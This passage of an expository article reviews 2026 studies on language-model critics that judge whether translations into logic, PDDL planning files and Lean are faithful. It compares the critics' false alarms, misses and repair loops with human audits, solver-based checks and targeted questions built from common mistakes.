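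The secretary could guard against this by asking which member the formula treats wrongly. The critic would have to name one of the four kinds of member, and the secretary could check that case against the English rule. A developer can do the same by asking for an input that makes the program fail. A long proof may have no such quick test, so a reader may have to follow much of the argument to reject one false complaint.

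Asking a model to explain its verdicts can produce more false critiques. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if code met its requirements. On one benchmark, asking GPT-4o for explanations cut the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to zero but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. Its reasons for these wrong rejections could include requirements that nobody had stated and imagined runtime problems. A developer would receive a plausible explanation with each one.

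Evidence on how often people accept such explanations is limited. The clearest evidence is that contractors passed on more invented bugs and nitpicks with CriticGPT's help than without it. In another OpenAI experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one contractor had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second contractors who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. McAleese and colleagues take this as evidence that CriticGPT found real errors, which is probably right for many of the answers. But the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and some of its critiques may have persuaded contractors to mark down good answers. Showing contractors false critiques of answers known to be correct would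 help separate these effects.

An explanation can also change how serious a fault seems. In the study of clinical notes, the physician rated more of the missing facts as critical after reading the critic's reasons. Here too, the critic may have helped by pointing out real dangers, or it may have unduly influenced the physician.

The developers in Cynthia and colleagues' study caught some mistakes that reviewers had stated confidently. One reviewer warned that a change had removed required setup steps for Java, and the developer replied that the steps had never existed. Another warned about an input problem that the code already handled four lines earlier. These developers knew their code well enough to object, but a developer who believed such a warning would probably have changed the code and closed the thread, and the study would have counted the comment as resolved.

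## Manual audits: translations into formal languages

A program can check that a translation into a formal language is well formed, but both the club's wrong formula, P → V, and the right one, V → P, pass that test. Someone has to read the formula and the English rule to decide whether they mean the same thing.

Comparing an output with a reference translation helps only partly, because the output can differ from the reference and still be correct. "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book or that each read some book, not necessarily the same one, and each meaning can be written as many equivalent formulas. Some researchers have therefore also had people read a sample of the outputs, and compared these readers' judgements with a critic's.

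### A loop that writes planning problems

A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions, such as the moves that stack blocks in a given order. It needs a problem file, written in a language called PDDL, that lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, an older and fairly small model, write these files from English descriptions. The model also received a file defining the possible actions.

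The loop accepts a problem file only if it passes five checks:

1. A program can read the file.
2. The file uses only declared objects and the relations that the definitions allow.
3. A planner finds a plan.
4. Another program confirms that the plan works.
5. A critic, again gpt-4.1-mini, judges that the file matches the English description.

If a check fails, the model gets its draft back with a report of the faults and revises it. The loop ends after three attempts, or sooner if the model returns the same file again. Only the critic compares the file with the description, so a file can pass the first four checks and still describe the wrong problem. For example, if the description calls for a red block on a blue one and the file specifies the reverse, the planner will stack them in the wrong order.

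On 60 descriptions from the Planetarium benchmark, with one worked example in the prompt, the loop accepted 31 files (51.7%) at the first attempt and 35 (58.3%) after repair. Rosa and colleagues compared the files with references that the loop had no access to, using a test that ignores object names and counts equivalent goals as matches. After repair, 25 files matched (41.7%), one more than before. Twelve of the 35 accepted files did not match.

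On 60 problems about depots, deliveries and satellites, repair seems to have done harm. Without a worked example, the number of accepted files rose from 24 to 25, but the number that matched the reference fell from 40 to 34. Since 40 files matched at the first attempt and only 24 were accepted, at least 16 matching files had failed a check. It was presumably the critic's check, because a copy of a solvable problem should pass the other four. The comparison with the reference was stricter here, requiring the same list of facts, so some of the revised files that didn't match may still have been faithful.

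Stronger models nearly closed the gap on Planetarium. With the worked example, the loop accepted 98% of GPT-5.5's files and all of Claude Opus 4.7's, and the same percentages matched the references. On problems involving time and quantities, the loop accepted all of Opus's files, but only 22% matched under the strict comparison. Some of the rest may still be faithful translations, but the researchers checked only gpt-4.1-mini's files by hand.

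### Twenty-four files checked by hand

For that check, Rosa and colleagues read 24 files and judged whether each was faithful to its description, whatever the reference said.

| | People judged it faithful | People judged it unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with people on 13 of the 24 files, whereas a critic that accepted everything would have agreed on 17. It caught four of the seven unfaithful files (57%) and accepted nine of the 17 faithful ones (53%), wrongly rejecting the other eight. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.55.

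There are too few cases to tell whether this critic is better than a coin flip. The 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 72% for its agreement with people and about 25% to 84% for its detection rate. A different verdict on one unfaithful file would have changed balanced accuracy by seven percentage points.

The sample also contains 12 accepted and 12 rejected files, probably by design. If so, the rates above reflect that choice and may not hold for the loop as a whole. The shares within each row are more reliable. People judged 75% of the accepted files faithful and 67% of the rejected ones, a difference of one file. The audit is therefore good evidence that this critic makes both kinds of error, but weak evidence of how often it makes them.

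Rosa and colleagues describe one error of each kind. In the first, the description asked for a plan that minimised how often a rover recharged. The file left out this requirement, but the critic accepted the file. In the second, the critic saw a contradiction between a crate being "clear" and resting on another crate. In this planning language, "clear" means that nothing is on top of the crate, so the file was correct. A targeted question about what to minimise would probably have exposed the first error. It is less certain that a targeted question would have prevented the second, because the critic had misunderstood a term.

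### A grammar and a solver instead of a critic

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) removed the critic from the decision. They worked with first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" to the kind of formula used for the voting rule. For a test called LongFaithCheck, they had three small models from 2024 translate long, artificial sentences, then asked the same models whether each translation was faithful. Of the 3,000 translations, 692 were correct.

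| Checker | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97.8% | 4.8% | 0.51 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 96.2% | 10.5% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Program that checks only the form | 100% | 55.8% | 0.78 |
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 99.6% | 0.998 |

The Mistral critic rejected only 110 of the 2,308 wrong formulas, although 1,288 of them were not well formed. A program that accepted every well-formed formula did far better than any of the critics.

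FOL-Proof checks a formula as follows:

1. A hand-written grammar of English finds the possible structures of the sentence.
2. A second program works out the possible scopes of words like "every" and "some", so that "Every student read a book" gets both of its meanings.
3. Fixed rules turn each meaning into a formula.
4. A solver, a program that reasons about formulas, searches for a situation in which the candidate and one of these formulas differ in truth value. If no such situation exists, the two are equivalent and FOL-Proof accepts the candidate.
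5. If the candidate differs from every formula that the rules could produce, and the search was complete, FOL-Proof rejects it. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

For the voting rule, the solver would compare V → P with the candidate P → V and could return the example of an unpaid member who may vote, without anyone having to think of it first.

But the fixed rules handle only a limited range of English, and Clark and Katz prepared a separate set for each collection of sentences, testing them partly on sentences from that collection. The near-perfect scores would therefore probably not carry over to ordinary prose. On one collection of simple facts and rules, FOL-Proof accepted 78% of the correct translations and gave no verdict on the rest. In another test, a reasoning program answered a question only if FOL-Proof had accepted the translation of every relevant sentence. Its answers were always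 right, but it answered only 26%, 70% and 57% of the questions in three collections.

The grammar also allows meanings that people rarely intend. For example, "Some A is not P" can mean "No A is P", and FOL-Proof accepted five formulas on LongFaithCheck because of this. On another collection, FOL-Proof accepted 42 formulas in which "As are not B" meant only that some A is not B.

### Repair with the right formula in view

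Clark and Katz gave a model up to three attempts to repair each of 500 translations that FOL-Proof had rejected. A repair counted as successful if FOL-Proof accepted the new formula.

| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| "Rejected, try again" | 4.8% |
| A short diagnosis of the fault | 22.8% |
| The diagnosis and a structural comparison with the nearest valid formulas | 22.2% |
| The same, with those formulas written out | 62.6% |
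| All of this, with situations in which the formulas differ | 61.6% |

Since FOL-Proof is almost always right about these sentences, the figures mostly measure how well the model revises. It repaired nearly five times as many formulas when given an accurate diagnosis as it did after a bare rejection, but still fewer than a quarter. The bare rejection may be a weak baseline because the model always wrote its most likely answer, which could easily be the same wrong formula again.

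The increase to 62.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the model was given a valid formula and still failed in more than a third of cases. Anyone who has the nearest valid formula could also use it directly instead of asking a model for a repair. A model could still be useful if it chose the meaning the writer intended, but this score counts any meaning the grammar allows as correct.

### Two stronger critics and Lean

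Critics did much better in a study of mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) collected 227 statements from university textbooks and had language models translate them into Lean. Lean compiles a statement if its parts fit together, regardless of its meaning. Two critics, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each compiling translation from 0 to 10, and it counted as accepted only if both gave it at least 9.

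In an independent audit, three people graded 59 translations that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, made of randomly chosen statements. The critics agreed with the majority of graders on 54 of them (91.5%).

| | Majority judged it faithful | Majority judged it unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled, critics accepted | 44 | 2 |
| Compiled, critics rejected | 3 | 4 |
| Did not compile | 0 | 6 |

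The last row is not evidence of the critics' accuracy, because translations that don't compile automatically count as unfaithful. Accepting every translation that compiled and rejecting the rest would have agreed with people on 53 of the 59, only one fewer than the critics. On the 53 translations that compiled, the critics caught four of the six unfaithful ones and wrongly rejected three of the 47 faithful ones, a balanced accuracy of about 0.80. This figure is imprecise because it depends on only six unfaithful translations.

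Better evidence comes from the researchers' own translation system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, which produced 198 translations that compiled. The critics accepted 131 and rejected 67. One reviewer read a sample of 70 accepted translations and found 67 faithful. Three reviewers read all the rejected ones and judged 54 unfaithful by majority vote. If the sample is typical, the critics caught about 91% of the unfaithful translations and wrongly rejected about 9% of the faithful ones.

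### What separates the audits

Researchers can compare the share of faithful outputs among those a critic accepts with the share among those it rejects, even if they chose how many of each to read.

| Audit | Faithful among accepted | Faithful among rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Planning files | 9 of 12 (75%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Lean, the researchers' agent | 67 of 70 (96%) | 13 of 67 (19%) |
| Lean, Aristotle, compiling translations only | 44 of 46 (96%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

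A rejection by the planning critic was barely informative, while a rejection of the agent's work in Lean was usually right. The most obvious difference is that the planning study used one small model as its critic, and the Lean study used two much larger ones that both had to approve.

The task probably matters too. A planning file lists between 13 and 23 starting facts on average, depending on the set of problems, and one wrong fact can spoil the file, whereas a Lean translation is usually a single theorem. Clark and Katz's results show that the same critic can do better on one task than on another. They made one small change to each correct formula and tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could tell the correct formulas from the altered ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.97 on a collection of short sentences, but only 0.74 on LongFaithCheck.

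Differences in the evidence the critics saw probably explain less. The planning critic saw the description, the definitions of the actions and the results of the other four checks, while the Lean critics saw only the original statement, the translation and whether it compiled. Nobody has run the same critic on both tasks, so the effects of model and task can't be fully separated.

The human verdicts are also uncertain. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of Aristotle's translations, and later checks in Lean found at least three unfaithful translations in the study that most reviewers had accepted. Two of the three reviewers in these audits also co-wrote the paper.

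### Translations that compile and mean something else

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much Lean's error messages help a repair loop. Their agent could use a specialised translation model, a search of Lean's mathematical library and the web, and a compiler that reported errors. They ran all eight combinations of these three tools on every statement.

On average, compiler feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but raised the share that the critics accepted by only 27.2. The other 22.1 points, or 45% of the gain in compilation, were translations that the critics considered unfaithful. People confirmed 81% of the critics' rejections for the agent with all three tools. If that share held for the other combinations of tools, about 18 of the 22 points would be real errors.

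One of the confirmed errors is in the translation of a textbook problem, which is to prove that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks like a literal translation, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every assumption without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Gemini gave this translation 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

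A long repair run was a sign that the translation might be wrong. When the agent had compiler feedback, the critics accepted 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. The extra steps may not have caused the errors, since harder statements need more steps. Adding the search tool to compiler feedback narrowed the gap between compiling and accepted translations by 8.1 points, but more than half of this was because fewer translations compiled. The rise in accepted translations was small enough that it could be due to chance.

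### When the writer is better than the critic

A rejection means less as the writer improves. In the notation of the first section, where D is the critic's detection rate, F its false-alarm rate and x the share of faulty outputs, the share of flags that are correct is

Dx / (Dx + F(1 − x)).

If D is 0.9 and F is 0.1, 79% of flags are correct when 30% of outputs are faulty, but only 8% of flags are correct when 1% of outputs are faulty.

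Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-5.2, this time as the only critic, rejected 54 compiling translations by two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the rejections and found only four real errors. They attributed the other 50 rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, to flawed textbook statements or to both. A repair loop with GPT-5.2 as its critic would therefore send back dozens of apparently sound translations along with the few faulty ones.

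This review may have missed a few errors, because it found 47 of the 57 unfaithful translations among rejections that people had already labelled, and because Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. But GPT-5.2 was certainly inconsistent in nine cases, where it gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent.

### Flags from calculations and from critics

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) combined critics with two mechanical checks. A numerical check turns a Lean statement into a calculation and evaluates it at sample points to find a counterexample. A vacuity check looks for statements that are only vacuously true. One version replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary claim and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, probably because the assumptions contradict each other.

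They ran these checks on a version of the *Beyond Compilation* data with 245 translations labelled correct and 106 incorrect. One critic in their combined method was GPT-5.5, which compared each translation with its source. The other was a pair of models that turned the Lean back into English and compared that English with the source.

| Method | Incorrect translations accepted (of 106) | Correct translations flagged | Balanced accuracy |
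|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, general question | 24 | 3.3% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5, general question | 10 | 11.4% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5, judging each component separately | 7 | 31.4% | 0.81 |
| All of Mei and Douglas's checks | 3 | 38.4% | 0.79 |

The balanced accuracies can be calculated from the counts in the paper. With GPT-5.5, splitting the verdict into components caught three more errors but nearly tripled the false alarms. The combined checks missed the fewest errors, as intended, but also flagged the most translations labelled correct.

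Some of those labels were wrong, however. Experts reviewed the flagged translations that the dataset called correct.

| Check | Flagged | Translation defect | Defect in the source | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 41 | 8 | 37 | 0 |
| Critics | 50 | 15 | 12 | 25 |
| Vacuity | 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The first two rows add up to slightly more than the number of flags, perhaps because some items have both kinds of defect. The review found 61 defects, so the false-alarm rate of the combined checks is much lower than it first appears. But 43 of the 61 were in the textbook statements, and the translations of those statements could have been faithful.

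In one such case, the source contained a false bound for all functions of a certain kind. The numerical check tested the bound on f(z) = eᶻ, which requires a constant C with |z| ≤ C|z|² for every small z. No constant works, because C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches zero. The critics correctly accepted the translation, since it matched the false statement, but the numerical check's flag would still be useful to someone building a library of true theorems.

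The vacuity check raised many false alarms, but it also found an error that all the critics missed, in a theorem whose proof Lean had accepted. A reference work lists certain zeros of a function in order of absolute value, but the Lean version required their real parts to increase. No complete list of the zeros has that property, so the assumptions contradict each other and any conclusion follows from them.

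Critics flagged 367 of 617 statements from six research projects. The experts confirmed defects in 205 of the flagged statements and rejected 143 as false alarms. They reviewed no others, so the number of defects that every check missed is unknown.

### From recurrent mistakes to targeted questions

An audit also yields a list of mistakes to ask about next time. The largest lists come from students' work. In *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026) studied 6,106 pairs of wrong and right formulas from logic courses. One frequent mistake was the reversed arrow from the voting rule.

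Killich and colleagues express each mistake as a rule for rewriting part of a formula, such as "swap the two sides of an arrow". A language model proposed the rules, and a program tested how many of the wrong formulas each rule would correct. Twenty-one groups of related rules accounted for 66% of the pairs, and all 248 groups accounted for 84%.

Each recurrent mistake can be turned into a question about a case where the wrong translation and the right one differ. The table below gives an illustrative question for each mistake. The first three mistakes come from the students and the rest from the audits of models.

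| Mistake | Targeted question |
|---|---|
| "B only if C" becomes C → B | Does the formula allow B without C? |
| "Neither A nor B" becomes "not both A and B" | Does the formula allow A without B? |
| "Not both" becomes "exactly one" | Does the formula allow neither? |
| A planning file omits what to minimise | Which line says what the plan should minimise? |
| A theorem's assumptions contradict each other | What example satisfies all the assumptions? |
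| Lean's inverse is zero when no inverse exists | Does the statement still hold for a matrix without an inverse? |

A program could produce many of these questions automatically. Starting from the club's wrong formula, P → V, it would apply the rule about arrows to get V → P, and a solver would find a member whom the two formulas treat differently, such as an unpaid voter. The critic would then only have to say whether the English rule lets that member vote, without reading either formula, which removes one source of error. According to Clark and Katz, a system called CLOVER already works similarly, finding situations where two candidate translations disagree and having a language model decide between them.

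The questions would also stay relevant, because a rule about arrows applies only to formulas that contain one. This could limit the false alarms that come with a long checklist. The questions would not help a critic that misreads the English rule itself.

The lists are also less complete for richer languages. In modal logic, which deals with necessity and possibility, the 38 most common groups of rules covered 40% of the students' mistakes. In a logic for describing how systems change over time, the 16 most common groups covered 20%. Models may make different mistakes from students, so a developer should ideally collect mistakes from the model that will translate.

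Questions can also come from the text being translated. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) chose 15 software requirements and wrote a checklist for each before collecting any translations. Each checklist listed the events a correct formula should mention, the operators it needed (such as "always" or "until"), how much of the formula each operator should apply to, and any condition or order of events. They then judged 450 formulas from six models by hand. A critic could check formulas against the same checklists, but Newcomb and Ochoa had to translate each requirement themselves to write them. If people had to do that for every new requirement, little of the translation would be left for the model.
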